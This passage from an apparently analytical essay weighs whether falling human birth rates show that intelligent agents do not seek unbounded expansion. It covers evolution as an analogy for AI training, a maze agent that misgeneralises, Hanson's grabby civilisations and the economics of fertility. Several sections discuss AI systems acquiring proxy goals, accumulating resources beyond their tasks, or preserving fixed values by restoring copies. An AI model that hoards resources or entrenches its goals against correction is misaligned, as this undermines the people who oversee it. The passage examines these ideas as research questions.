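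In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala rejects the idea that evolution set humans a target which they then missed. Sotala regards fitness as a measure of how strongly selection acts. On this view, evolution gave us particular desires, such as those for sweet food and sex, and we still have them. If Sotala is right, it is misleading to say that evolution failed. But birth rates are still a poor guide to how hard people pursue those desires, because the number of children they had was only ever a by-product of pursuing them.

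### The desires that lasted

Dynomight tried to judge how well each of these desires has survived, using a list of seven from the psychology literature. A score of 10 means that modern people pursue a desire as strongly as their ancestors did, and 0 means they ignore it.

| Desire | Score |
|---|---|
| Status and esteem | 10 |
| Food, warmth and other bodily needs | 9.5 |
| Safety | 9 |
| Finding a mate | 8 |
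| Keeping a mate | 8 |
| Parenting | 7 |
| Friends and family | 6 |

The scores average 8.2, but Dynomight admits to making them up, so the average proves nothing. The scores are useful mainly for clearly stating the view that people have kept most of the desires that once led to reproduction, but hardly anyone pursues reproduction in the most effective way. Dynomight also takes seriously the objection that sperm donation is a special case, and that birth rates are falling mainly because people do not care enough about being parents. If so, one of the proxies, the desire to be a parent, has turned out to be weak as well as diverging from fitness.

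The high score for status follows a point by Eli Tyre, whose writing inspired Dynomight's. People spend decades trying to win admiration through careers, such as scientist or film star, that did not exist in the environment where humans evolved. Tyre claims that natural selection somehow connected human planning to something as abstract as status, and that the connection survived the arrival of industrial civilisation, but not that evolution succeeded in making humans pursue genetic fitness. This is easy to exaggerate, since almost any choice can look like status-seeking afterwards, and a simpler wish to be liked might lead to the same careers. But if Tyre is right, the desire for status is one of the most durable human desires. Money can often serve it, but a whole society can never satisfy it, because one person can rise in rank only if another falls.

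The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that the desire for status caused fertility to fall. *We Moderns Are Status-Mad* argues that before the industrial revolution, average wealth rarely differed much between societies for long, so a person's absolute wealth was a good sign of rank. If humans evolved to judge their rank this way, then nearly everyone began to feel important as whole societies became rich. Important people had good reason to seek still higher rank before having children, since a king or queen could have a great many descendants. Hanson later noticed that real kings did have many children, so something must have prompted them that rich people today do not experience, perhaps seeing others obey their orders.

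Hanson's hypothesis fits a long list of modern trends, from longer lives to more schooling, but Hanson knew about these trends when proposing it, so the fit is not a strong test. If the hypothesis is true, it weakens the claim that every intelligent species will stop replacing itself. Humans could instead have evolved to judge their wealth against their neighbours'. Hanson thinks that most of the changes of the past few centuries would then have been much weaker or not have happened, and that some alien species may have evolved that way.

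### How far training resembles evolution

Many people who discuss the gap between fitness and human desires also want to draw lessons about AI from it. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that they cannot. In the maze experiment, the researchers trained one agent and then moved it to a new environment. No human has trained in the Stone Age and then moved to a modern city, because every brain starts learning at birth from its own surroundings. An ancient human and a modern one are therefore more like two separate training runs of the same design.

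Evolution influences only the brain's design, and only a little in each generation. Pope estimates that a brain updating twice a second would make about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, all without supervision from evolution. No sensible AI developer would leave a system to learn unsupervised for so long. Pope therefore regards the "near-total misalignment" between genetic fitness and human values as a predictable result of how evolution works, and no reason to expect the same from AI training.

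Yudkowsky and Soares also recognise large differences between natural selection and gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* explains that natural selection could shape humans only through about 750 megabytes of DNA, while gradient descent directly adjusts each of a network's billions of parameters. But they think this makes AI systems less likely than humans to develop real honesty or friendship. Genes had too little room to encode a complete guide to deceiving people, and it was simpler to build people who were sometimes honest.

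Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a loose analogy, and replaces it with an imaginary designer called Ev. She gives humans a brain that learns and innate drives chosen to give them high genetic fitness in the Africa of 100,000 years ago. She then leaves, and returns today to find people playing video games, taking contraceptive pills and showing no interest in paying to become sperm donors. Ev resembles an AI programmer more closely than evolution does, because a programmer also chooses what a learning system will find rewarding and may be surprised by what it ends up wanting. Byrnes concedes that programmers could supervise their systems far more closely than Ev did.

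Pope's criticism raises a difficulty for the reply. The agent in the maze had finished learning before keys became plentiful, so it kept its old goal in new surroundings. People growing up today are still learning, and they may acquire goals that their ancestors did not have. The criticism does not save the fertility argument, however, because Pope accepts that humans do not pursue genetic fitness.

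Culture could have changed how much people want children. In the past, people had not only desires but also beliefs that encouraged them to have children, such as the belief that God wants humans to be fruitful. The printing press and later technologies exposed people to rival ideas, which could spread much faster than genes could change. Dynomight guesses that someone who grew up in a culture that looked down on having babies would be less interested in having them. If contraception explains most of the fall in fertility, people may want much the same things as before. But if new ideas explain most of it, people's wants have changed, and those ideas might also have reduced their desire for wealth or power.

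### Small families as a hidden strategy

The reply also assumes that small families reduce genetic fitness, which may be wrong. A couple whose two children are healthy and rich enough to have three each would have six grandchildren, while a couple whose five poorer children have one each would have five. If this happened often, having fewer children would be a way to have more descendants later, and falling fertility would not be evidence even against reproductive expansion.

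*When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008) used church registers to follow three generations of Finnish families in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. It reports evidence of a trade-off between the number of children a woman had and how well those children did. According to *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, many evolutionary demographers have argued that modern low fertility may be adaptive in a similar way. But *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that much of the early research was theoretical, and examined whether low fertility could be advantageous in the long run rather than what people actually did.

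Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested the idea on 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They used national registers to trace these people's descendants to the end of 2009. They also had data on the social position of each person's parents and how many children those parents had, an average of 3.2.

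People from families of one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher, and incomes about a fifth of a standard deviation higher, than people from families of seven or more. They were also much more likely to go to university. These advantages were greatest in families that already had a high social position. Some were still present among the parents' great-grandchildren, but they shrank with each generation. The size of the original family explained 2.0% of the variation in education among the parents' children, 1.1% among their grandchildren and 0.3% among their great-grandchildren.

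This success did not lead to more descendants. Children in small families were somewhat more likely to survive, but later generations were no more likely to reach the age of 16 or to marry by 40, and they did not have more children of their own. To compare long-term results, Goodman and colleagues gave each person born between 1915 and 1929 a fitness score:

F = r₁v₁ + r₂v₂ + … + rₙvₙ

The score is the sum of r × v over all living descendants. Here r is the share of the person's genes that the descendant carries, which is 1/2 for a child, 1/4 for a grandchild and 1/8 for a great-grandchild, and v is the number of further children the descendant can expect to have at Swedish birth and death rates for 2009. For example, suppose a woman of 90 has children who are too old to have more children themselves, so they add nothing to her score. She also has four grandchildren who can each expect one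 more child, and a baby great-granddaughter who can expect 1.8. Her score is 4 × 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 1.8, or about 1.2.

The fitness score rose in almost a straight line with the number of children, whether people came from high or low social positions. If small families were a good long-term strategy, the score should have peaked at a moderate number of children, or at least levelled off among people with the most. The people studied had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than the number that would have given them the most descendants. The correlation between number of children and fitness score was 0.84. Some correlation was inevitable, since nobody can have grandchildren without having children, but the absence of any levelling off is still evidence against the idea that small families lead to more descendants in the long run.

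The study covers one generation from one part of Sweden, which has a generous welfare state, and the score leaves out any help people gave to their nieces and nephews. Someone might also argue that a family's wealth matters most in a famine or an invasion, and Sweden had neither during these years. But such disasters would have to be common or severe enough to make up for the descendants lost in every ordinary generation.

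Goodman and colleagues' results fit an explanation by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan. He argues that humans evolved to seek wealth and status, and to limit family size in pursuit of them, because these advantages used to predict whether children would survive and reproduce. In modern Sweden nearly all children survive, so the same behaviour raises a family's social position but leaves it with fewer descendants. People born into high-ranking households still had slightly more children, largely because men from low-ranking households were more often childless, but this advantage did not continue in later generations.

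### Modest goals and boundless ones

The Swedish families are evidence that people have goals other than reproduction, but not that they pursue those goals without limit. Parents who have only one child to pay for a good education might be content once the child has a secure job, or they might go on to seek a fortune. Their family size is the same either way, so the reply removes a piece of evidence against resource-seeking but adds none for it.

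In the maze experiment, keys were useful only for opening chests, but the agent came to collect them even when it had no use for them. This may seem to suggest that an agent trained on tasks where money or computing power was always scarce could come to value them for their own sake, and keep accumulating them after it had enough for every task. Wealth may have become a final goal for some people in much the same way.

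But a learner can also pick up a proxy much more modest than the goal its designers intended. Suppose a company trains an agent to maximise a warehouse's profits, and in training the most profitable warehouses always have tidy shelves. The agent might come to care only about tidy shelves, and one small warehouse might be enough to satisfy it. An advocate of instrumental convergence could answer that even this agent would have a use for more resources, because they would help it protect its shelves. That answer depends on Bostrom's argument about the usefulness of resources, and human birth rates neither strengthen nor weaken it.

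## The argument that those who do expand inherit the future

Supporters of the third position think that the preferences of most intelligent agents matter little in the long run. Even if nearly all agents prefer to stay small, the descendants of the few that expand will eventually outnumber everyone else if they keep expanding.

Suppose there are 1,000 civilisations with one inhabited world each. In 999 of them, people are content to stay on that world. The last doubles its number of worlds every 10,000 years, because the people on each new world go on settling others at the same rate. After 100,000 years it has 1,024 worlds, slightly more than all the others together, and after 200,000 years it has about a million. By then, nearly every inhabited world belongs to people who expand, even though nobody has changed their mind and a survey at the start would have found that intelligent beings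 almost never expand.

This claim about lineage expansion requires only that agents differ and that descendants resemble their ancestors. It does not require agents in general to have any drive to expand. Gros could treat a few committed civilisations as harmless exceptions because he assumed colonies do not inherit their founders' commitment.

If the third position is right, the average number of children per woman is weak evidence about the distant future. It matters more whether children from unusually large families will have large families themselves. A similar question arises for software that can copy itself.

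### Competing colonists

Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) applies the argument to settlers in space and tries to describe how some of our descendants will live in a million years. Nobody can foresee a million years of inventions, so Hanson assumes that by then people have found nearly all the useful ones and that everyone has them. In the scenario, our descendants spread outward from Earth without meeting aliens and cannot travel or send messages faster than light.

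The resources colonists need are concentrated in "oases", such as stars, with almost nothing in between. They send a seed to an empty oasis. It could be as small as a grain of pollen or as large as a battleship, and it grows into an economy with mines, factories and generators. When local growth slows, the colony launches seeds of its own. Long voyages fail more often than short ones, so the quickest way to go very far is to stop often.

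Some colonists use up the resources where they settle as fast as they can and move on, while others would rather stay and live well. Nothing forces the second group to change, but they fall behind, even if they are only slightly slower. Suppose one group's frontier advances at 10% of the speed of light, including stops, and another's at 9.9%. After half a million years, the faster group is 50,000 light-years from Earth and the slower one 49,500, so everyone in the outermost 500 light-years belongs to the faster group.

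The same thing then happens within the faster group. After many generations, all the colonists at the front behave in much the same way, because those who behaved differently have fallen behind. They spend almost nothing on luxuries and do not care what becomes of an oasis once their seeds have left. Hanson thinks their lives would be as hard as those of most wild animals, or of most people in history who lived at subsistence level.

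A strong government could prevent this if it kept every colonist to the same goals for a million years. If those goals favoured slow colonisation, colonisation would be slow. But it would have to establish control around the time interstellar travel first becomes possible. While the region around Earth is still growing and inventing, it can send richer and better-equipped expeditions after anyone who breaks the rules. Once growth there slows, distance protects the rule-breakers. If the frontier is 1,000 light-years away and moving at half the speed of light, an order sent from Earth at the speed of light takes 2,000 years to reach it.

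Hanson says the analysis needs goals and habits that stay stable from one generation to the next, many generations of colonists, and enough variety among them. He sees at least a 5% chance that all his assumptions fit at least 5% of our descendants. That is a modest claim, but the third position could hold even if most of the details were wrong. For example, even if frontier life turned out to be comfortable, the lineage would still expand as long as some colonists kept moving and raised successors who did the same.

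### One exception is enough

The same reasoning is a problem for any theory in which all civilisations stay small. Hart used a form of it when he objected that a loss of motivation would have to affect every civilisation. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* uses the term "monocultural fallacy" for the mistake of taking an explanation that might fit one culture of one species and applying it to every culture of every species throughout the history of the galaxy.

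Hart illustrated the point with imaginary inhabitants of a planet orbiting the star Vega. Perhaps they had no interest in space travel in 600,000 BC, but their descendants a thousand years later might have been more interested, and so might later generations. Even if the Vegans never changed, that would not explain why nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair. To explain the absence of visitors, a lack of interest must therefore hold for every civilisation at every time, and for every faction that could launch its own ship.

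Suppose there are 1,000 independent groups, and each has a 99% chance of staying put. The chance that all of them stay is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. For an even chance that nobody leaves, each group would need about a 99.93% chance of staying. The requirement gets stricter over time. If each group faces the choice again in each of 100 generations, there are 100,000 occasions on which someone might leave. Even if the chance of staying is 99.99% on every occasion, the chance that nobody ever leaves is about 1 in 22,000.

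These figures assume that each group chooses independently, but groups on the same planet trade, copy one another and live under similar laws. Human fertility fell in nearly every country within a few generations, which would be very unlikely if the countries had been independent. If there is a 50% chance that some common cause keeps all 1,000 groups at home, and they otherwise choose independently, the chance that everyone stays rises from 0.004% to just over 50%. Anyone who thinks all civilisations stay small therefore needs a common cause, and fashion or shared culture cannot be that cause for civilisations that have never been in contact.

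A physical limit could affect every civilisation, such as the limit on exponential growth that Haqq-Misra and Baum propose. But that limit still permits slow colonisation, and *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* calculates that even slow colonists would fill the galaxy in less than a billion years. The galaxy is about ten billion years old. Another possible defence is that only a handful of civilisations have ever existed, so there were few chances for an exception. In that case, though, the empty sky would be explained mostly by the rarity of intelligent life.

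*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* applies the same reasoning to humans. Earth's population may stabilise soon for sociological reasons, but this need not be evidence about the species' long-term future if it expands into space. One country's decision not to increase its energy supply would not mean that humanity as a whole had stopped for ever.

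The objection is strong against the claim that nobody will ever try to expand, but weaker as an argument that someone will succeed. As in Gros's model, a line of colonies dies out if each one founds fewer than one successor on average. To succeed, a group must therefore be both fertile and willing to expand, and its colonies must remain so.

### Grabby civilisations

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) modelled a universe dominated by civilisations that expand. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the regions it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. They consider individual motives mostly irrelevant to this kind of selection. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of civilisations ever expand this way, but those few could affect the universe far out of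 proportion to their number.

Hanson and colleagues' evidence is that humans seem to have appeared surprisingly early. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but the longest-lived stars last about two thousand times as long as the Sun. Producing a technological species probably took several very unlikely evolutionary "hard steps". If there are n steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 2⁶, or 64, times the chance. Most civilisations should therefore arise on long-lived planets in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there were both fewer than three hard steps and no planets that stay habitable for more than 50 billion years.

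They explain our early appearance by arguing that if grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe and prevent new ones from arising in their territory, a civilisation like ours can only appear before that happens.

The model has three parameters:

| Parameter | How Hanson and colleagues estimate it |
|---|---|
| The power n, which sets how steeply the chance of a new grabby civilisation rises with time | From the timing of major events in Earth's history |
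| The overall rate at which grabby civilisations appear | By treating humanity's date as a typical one for the birth of a grabby civilisation |
| The speed at which they expand | From the fact that we see no alien-controlled regions in the sky |

The estimate of n, the number of hard steps, relies on their timing. On a planet where all of them happened while it was habitable, they tend to be evenly spaced, however difficult each one was. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, so with n steps the average gap should be 5.4/(n + 1) billion years. Life took roughly 0.4 billion years to appear, which implies 12.5 steps. About 1.1 billion years remain before Earth becomes uninhabitable for complex life, which implies 3.9. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle value and regard anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

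Hanson and colleagues use a selection effect to infer that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light. If they expanded slowly, we would have plenty of time to see them coming, and the regions they controlled would usually look much larger than the full Moon, but we see nothing. A civilisation that expands at nearly the speed of light arrives soon after its light does, so it already controls most of the places from which anyone could see it.

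With these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one between 200 million and 2 billion years from now. Expansion does not have to be common in this model. In one version, grabby civilisations develop out of quiet ones, and we should expect even one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 become grabby. Even if 9,999 of every 10,000 civilisations dwindled, the rest could still end up controlling almost all of the universe.

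### Does our early date support this?

Friederich and Wenmackers (2023) argue in *The future of intelligence in the Universe* that the inference from our early date is fallacious. They compare it to the Doomsday argument, which concludes that humanity will probably die out soon because we would otherwise be surprisingly early among all the humans who will ever live. Both arguments require us to set aside everything we know about our place in history and then work out how surprising that place is. For the grabby model, we would have to reason as if we knew when and where habitable planets exist but not which of them we live on. It is hard to say what anyone in that state should believe about the future of the universe, and the conclusion depends heavily on those initial beliefs.

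The method can also give the opposite answer. Suppose, using invented figures, that in a crowded future grabby civilisations fill the universe early, so only 1,000 young civilisations like ours ever exist. In a quiet future, nobody expands, and a million young civilisations arise over trillions of years. If we were equally likely to be any of the young civilisations, we would be certain to be among the first 1,000 in the crowded future, but would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance in the quiet one. Being among the first 1,000 would therefore favour the crowded future by 1,000 to 1.

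But the crowded future also contains enormous numbers of people in grabby civilisations. Suppose only one in a million of its inhabitants lives in a young civilisation, and that we could equally well have been any inhabitant. Then our chance of being in a young civilisation is one in a million in the crowded future, while our chance of being among the first 1,000 in the quiet future is still 1 in 1,000. Counted this way, the same early date favours the quiet future by 1,000 to 1. Unless someone can show which way of counting is right, our date is poor evidence for either future.

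Friederich and Wenmackers also think the grabby hypothesis starts with a low probability because it combines at least five assumptions. Grabby civilisations must arise at a rate that follows a power law, expand fast, last a very long time, change their territory visibly and prevent new civilisations from arising. If each assumption independently had a 50% chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be about 3%.

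Friederich and Wenmackers' most important objection for the third position is that selection can favour fast and lasting civilisations only if some exist. Interstellar travel might be impossible, or advanced technology might destroy every civilisation that invents it. Or perhaps, as Sagan and Newman suggested, only peaceful civilisations survive for long, and they do not conquer galaxies. However, Friederich and Wenmackers accept that such an obstacle must be insurmountable. If it is merely very difficult, the few civilisations that overcome it will still come to dominate, provided there are enough of them. The objection therefore weakens confidence that such civilisations exist, but leaves the reasoning about what they would do largely intact.

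They also doubt that a fast civilisation would be easy to see. It might avoid conspicuous engineering to share space with others or to avoid attracting attackers. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) similarly argues that the lack of visible galaxy-wide civilisations does not rule out quiet expansion by machines. The possibility of quiet expansion makes the empty sky weaker evidence against expansion, but it also weakens the grabby model. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that if alien regions look only subtly different from empty space, we cannot work out from current observations how fast the aliens expand.

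### What could stop the process

Writers on this subject discuss coordination more than any other remedy. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes futures in which unrestrained competition keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. He argues that under certain conditions the only way to avoid this would be a globally coordinated policy to change which traits lead to success. For example, an authority could tax colonists who put all their resources into founding more colonies, so that those who spent some time on music or friendship were no longer at a disadvantage.

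Bostrom calls an authority that could do this a singleton. According to *What is a Singleton?*, a world government is only one type, and all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems.

A singleton would prevent competition from deciding the future, but it might expand anyway. If its goals required a great deal of matter and energy, it could settle the galaxy with no rivals to slow it down. So coordination defeats the argument from selection, but it doesn't show that a coordinated civilisation would stay small.

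In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi considers how likely competition is to push the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. This may have happened with farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die, until nearly everyone was a farmer.

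Assadi names three conditions that could prevent a repetition: a world government, strong coordination among many independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence. If competition is bound to prevail without any of them, then:

P(competition decides) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

Someone who gives each condition an even chance, given that the earlier ones fail, should put the probability that competition decides at 12.5% or more. To lower that minimum below 1% with three equal chances, each chance would have to be nearly 79%. The probability that competition decides covers any outcome competition produces, and competition might reward something other than expansion.

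Independent parties sometimes coordinate without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along by one spot each day, so that everyone had a turn at the best places. They enforced the rules themselves, but they could see one another's boats. People trying to restrain colonists a thousand light-years away would see only what the colonists had been doing a thousand years earlier.

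Defence can let people keep their way of life despite competitors. The Andamanese of the Indian Ocean may have remained hunter-gatherers because farmers could not reach their islands by sea. Hanson assumes that defence is also easy in space, since even a moderately developed colony can repel invaders with far fewer resources than the invasion would take. If so, colonists who stop expanding and settle behind the frontier can live as they please, and their customs may last for a very long time. But the frontier keeps moving, because the colonists there are taking empty places that nobody is defending. Anyone who wanted to stop them by defending those places would have to expand to get there first.

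Selection would also fail if there were no lasting differences between colonists. Assadi suggests that AI systems with human-level abilities might preserve a civilisation's values indefinitely, because they need not age or die and could restore themselves from an earlier copy if their goals drifted. If every colony started with the same values and kept them, selection could not favour the values of one colony over those of another. But if even one colony started with a commitment to expand, the same technology would preserve that commitment.

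None of this would show in birth rates yet. Assadi gives two reasons we may underestimate competition today. Technology changes so quickly that practices suited to one period have no time to spread before the next begins, and people are rich enough to do many things that bring no competitive advantage. If progress eventually stops, selection will have time to catch up, and population growth might bring incomes back down to subsistence. That last step assumes that population will start growing again once the world stops getting richer, which depends on why wealth and education lowered fertility.

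## Why richer and better-educated people have fewer children

If wealth and education weaken the desire for children, there is no reason to expect a society that stays rich to start growing again. If they only make children more expensive, people still want them, and births could recover when the cost falls. The difference also matters for nonhuman agents, because an agent that could copy itself cheaply would not face the costs that a well-paid parent does.

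*The Economics of Fertility* (Doepke, Hannusch and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 1970 almost every country with an income below $1,000 per person had a total fertility rate above five, while most countries above $20,000 had a rate below three. This correlation cannot settle whether richer people have less desire for children. A weaker desire would explain why they have fewer children even though people usually buy more of most things as they get richer. But in 1960 the economist Gary Becker proposed an explanation that does not require the desire for children to change.

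### The price of a parent's time

Becker treated children as something parents want and choose to spend on. Economists who built on this work stressed that much of the cost of a child is the parents' time. A parent who could earn $10 an hour gives up $10 for each hour spent looking after a child instead of working, and one who could earn $50 gives up $50. Higher wages therefore let parents afford more children but also make each child more expensive.

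A small model shows how the second effect can win. A parent has one unit of time, and each of n children takes up a share t of it. The parent works for the rest of the time at wage w and spends the earnings on consumption, c:

c = w(1 − tn)

The parent chooses n to make the following as large as possible:

log(c + b) + g log(n)

Here g measures how much the parent wants children compared with consumption, and b is consumption that the parent does not have to buy, such as vegetables from the garden or clothes made at home. At the best choice, the benefit of slightly more children, g/n, equals the cost of the lost earnings, wt/(c + b). Substituting for c and solving for n gives:

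n = [g / (t(1 + g))] × (1 + b/w)

With g = 0.25, t = 0.1 and b = 1.5, the part in square brackets equals 2, and fertility falls as the wage rises.

| Wage (w) | Earnings lost per child (wt) | Children (n) | Consumption bought (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 7.7 |

Because g is 0.25 in every row, the parent wants children just as much at wage 10 as at wage 1, but has fewer because each one costs ten times as much. Someone who saw only the wages and the number of children might wrongly conclude that wealth had weakened the desire for a family.

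The result depends on b, which makes bought consumption matter more as people grow richer. At wage 1, the parent buys 0.5 and gets 1.5 without buying it, so doubling the purchases would raise total consumption by only 25%. At wage 10, doubling them would raise it by 84%, so giving up earnings to look after a child is a greater sacrifice. If b is zero, the formula gives two children at every wage, because a higher wage makes the parent richer and each child more expensive in the same proportion. The cost of time alone therefore does not explain falling fertility. A critic could fairly object that b is an assumption about what people value, chosen because it gives the right answer.

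But researchers can test the theory without knowing b. If wealth itself reduced the desire for children, extra money should lower fertility wherever it came from, whereas if the price of time is responsible, money that does not raise a parent's wage should increase fertility.

The evidence mostly supports the second prediction. Doepke and colleagues report that studies designed to isolate the effect of men's income usually find that fertility rises with it. Kearney and Levine (2026), in *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?*, describe research on American house prices in the 2000s, which found that a $10,000 rise increased births by 5% among homeowners and reduced them by 2.4% among non-owners. In Brazil, a lottery decided when people received credit to buy a home, and those who won in their twenties ended up with more children than those who won in their thirties. These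 results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people want fewer children simply because they are rich.

### Spending more on each child

Parents also choose how much to spend on each child, for example on a bigger house, better food or more years of education. Becker called this investment child "quality", a term that does not refer to the child's worth. In 1973, Becker and Gregg Lewis worked out how spending per child interacts with the number of children.

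If parents spend $5,000 a year on each child, another child treated the same way costs another $5,000 a year. If they spend $20,000 on each, another child costs $20,000. The number of children also affects the cost of spending more on each one. Spending an extra $1,000 a year on every child costs parents of two $2,000 and parents of five $5,000. A small move towards smaller families therefore makes it cheaper to spend more per child, and that higher spending makes another child more expensive.

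Doepke and colleagues include this choice in a model in which education raises a child's skills. If b is zero, and the letters otherwise have the same meaning as before, their solution is:

n = [g / (1 + g)] × (1 − r) / (t − ps/w)

Here r is the return to education, p is the price of education, and s is the skills a child would have without any schooling. If one parent's wage rises while the price of education stays the same, that parent has fewer children and educates them more. But education consists largely of teachers' time, so if all wages rise together, including teachers' wages, p/w and fertility do not change. Economic growth reduces fertility across a whole country only if it raises r. If r rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the number of children halves.

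In this model, a country can become ten times richer without births falling if the return on education stays the same. Fertility falls when that return rises, because education becomes a more rewarding way for parents to spend money on their children.

History fits this explanation only in part. Schooling increased in Europe, the United States and Japan as fertility fell, but it also kept increasing during the baby boom after the Second World War, when fertility rose. In rich countries today, researchers can no longer detect the trade-off between the number of children and spending on each. Doepke and colleagues think one reason is that children there no longer work and most stay in education into adulthood, so parents no longer have to choose between a child's schooling and earnings.

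### Women's pay and education

Mothers have usually done most of the childcare, so the price of a child depends mainly on what women can earn. The first model covers this case if b stands for a husband's pay and w for his wife's. The couple then have more children if his pay rises and fewer if hers does. American women who worked full-time earned less than half as much as men in the late nineteenth century and earn about 80% as much now. When a wife's pay rises from 50% to 80% of her husband's, the factor (1 + b/w) falls from 3 to 2.25, so the couple have a quarter fewer children.

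The same mechanism may have worked in reverse during the baby boom. Many American women took jobs during the war and kept them afterwards. Doepke and two other economists argue that younger women then faced more competition for the jobs open to them, so their wages fell, and many married and had children earlier. Baby booms were larger in American states that sent a larger share of their men to war, and larger in Allied countries than in neutral ones such as Sweden and Switzerland. Other researchers found that the comparison between states does not always hold once they allow for different trends in different kinds of state. But they also found that in counties that lost more men, more women were working in 1950 and fertility was lower during the boom, which also suggests that women's job opportunities affected fertility.

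The effect of education is harder to judge. Better-educated women have historically had fewer children, but girls who wanted careers and small families may also have chosen to stay at school longer. Two teams avoided this problem by studying differences in schooling caused by school rules. Monstad, Propper and Salvanes used a rise in the school-leaving age, which keeps some girls in school who would otherwise have left. McCrary and Royer used cut-off dates for starting school, which can lead girls born a few days apart to get different amounts of schooling. Both teams concluded that more education does not lower fertility.

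These studies measure the effect of a little more schooling on girls who did not choose it. A medical degree followed by thirty years of work might have a much larger effect, and so might a change in what a whole generation of women expects to do. Still, the studies are a reason not to treat the usual correlation as proof that learning more makes people want fewer children.

Goldin (2025), in *The Downside of Fertility*, attributes the fertility decline from the 1970s to the early 2000s to women's greater autonomy and a mismatch between what men and women want. Women often gain more than men from giving up traditional roles. If a woman with a career expects her husband to leave the childcare to her, she may delay having children or decide against it. Kearney and Levine cite research that found that couples are likely to have a child only if both partners want one, and that in low-fertility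 countries the woman is often the one who does not.

Births can stay low even if most people want a child, because both partners have to agree. Suppose 60% of men and 60% of women want another child, and that partners' wishes are unrelated. Then both partners want one in only 36% of couples. Real partners probably agree more often than that, but birth rates still depend on both partners' wishes, so they are an imperfect measure of how much each person wants to reproduce.

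### Fewer deaths and better contraception

Parents who want three surviving children need four births on average if a quarter of children die before adulthood, but only three if almost none die. When child deaths fall this much, births fall by a quarter, even though parents want and raise as many surviving children as before.

Lower child mortality can explain part of the early decline in fertility, but not why families kept shrinking to one or two children in countries where nearly every child already survived. The declines in births and deaths were also only loosely linked in time. *Demographic Transitions* (Fernández-Villaverde and Guner, 2026) compared them across countries and found that the two declines began at different times and under different economic conditions.

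Modern contraception came too late to have started the decline. In most of the eleven rich countries that Doepke and colleagues follow, women averaged between four and five children for most of the nineteenth century, but well below four by the First World War. The contraceptive pill went on sale around 1960. Couples who wanted fewer children had already found other ways to limit births, including late marriage, abstinence and withdrawal.

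Contraception probably had more influence on the later decline. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) suggests that birth control may help explain why fertility has fallen since the late 1970s, and that its effect was delayed because it was often harder to get than simple accounts imply. Restricting birth control can raise births for a while. Births jumped after Romania suddenly banned abortion in the 1960s, but Goldin notes that such episodes rarely lead to a lasting increase.

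To the extent that contraception explains the fall in fertility, people in the past had more children than they wanted. The pill would have let a woman who wanted four children stop at four instead of having seven, without changing how many she wanted.

### Shifting priorities

With the first model's original figures, fertility approaches two as wages rise but never falls below it. The American total fertility rate is 1.62, and some countries in East Asia are at one or below. Higher wages cannot bring fertility that low in the model, so something else must have changed.

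Kearney and Levine think parenthood has become less central to adult life, a change they call "shifting priorities". Young adults have more ways to spend their time, from travel and online communities to careers that give them a sense of identity. Parents are now expected to give each child more attention, and people whose friends and colleagues are childless feel less pressure to have children. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, American adults were far more likely to say that a fulfilling life requires a career or close friends than to say it requires children.

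Kearney, Levine and Pardue first looked for simpler explanations for the fall in American births, such as events in particular years or places, and concluded that these generally could not account for it. Kearney and Levine instead compare women born in different periods. Each recent group of American women has had fewer children by a given age than the previous one, and the gaps are now so large that the youngest are unlikely to catch up.

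They also argue that if money were the main obstacle, financial help should have a large effect. The evidence suggests that it does not:

| Policy | Effect on fertility |
|---|---|
| Cash that raises a household's budget by 10% | Between 0.5% and 4.1% more births |
| Longer paid leave in California, Norway, Sweden and Austria | No effect on the number of children women eventually have |
| $280 billion of extra spending on childcare in the United States | A rise in the total fertility rate from 1.62 to 1.64 |

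The first row comes from a review of about two dozen articles. For a typical American household, the payment would be about $8,500, and even by the highest estimate it would raise the total fertility rate only to 1.69. The parent in the model responds more strongly. A parent with a wage of 10 who receives an unearned sum worth 10% of what the household buys has about 7% more children. The model's figures are only illustrative, but the comparison suggests that a theory based on price alone may overstate how much people adjust family size to their budgets.

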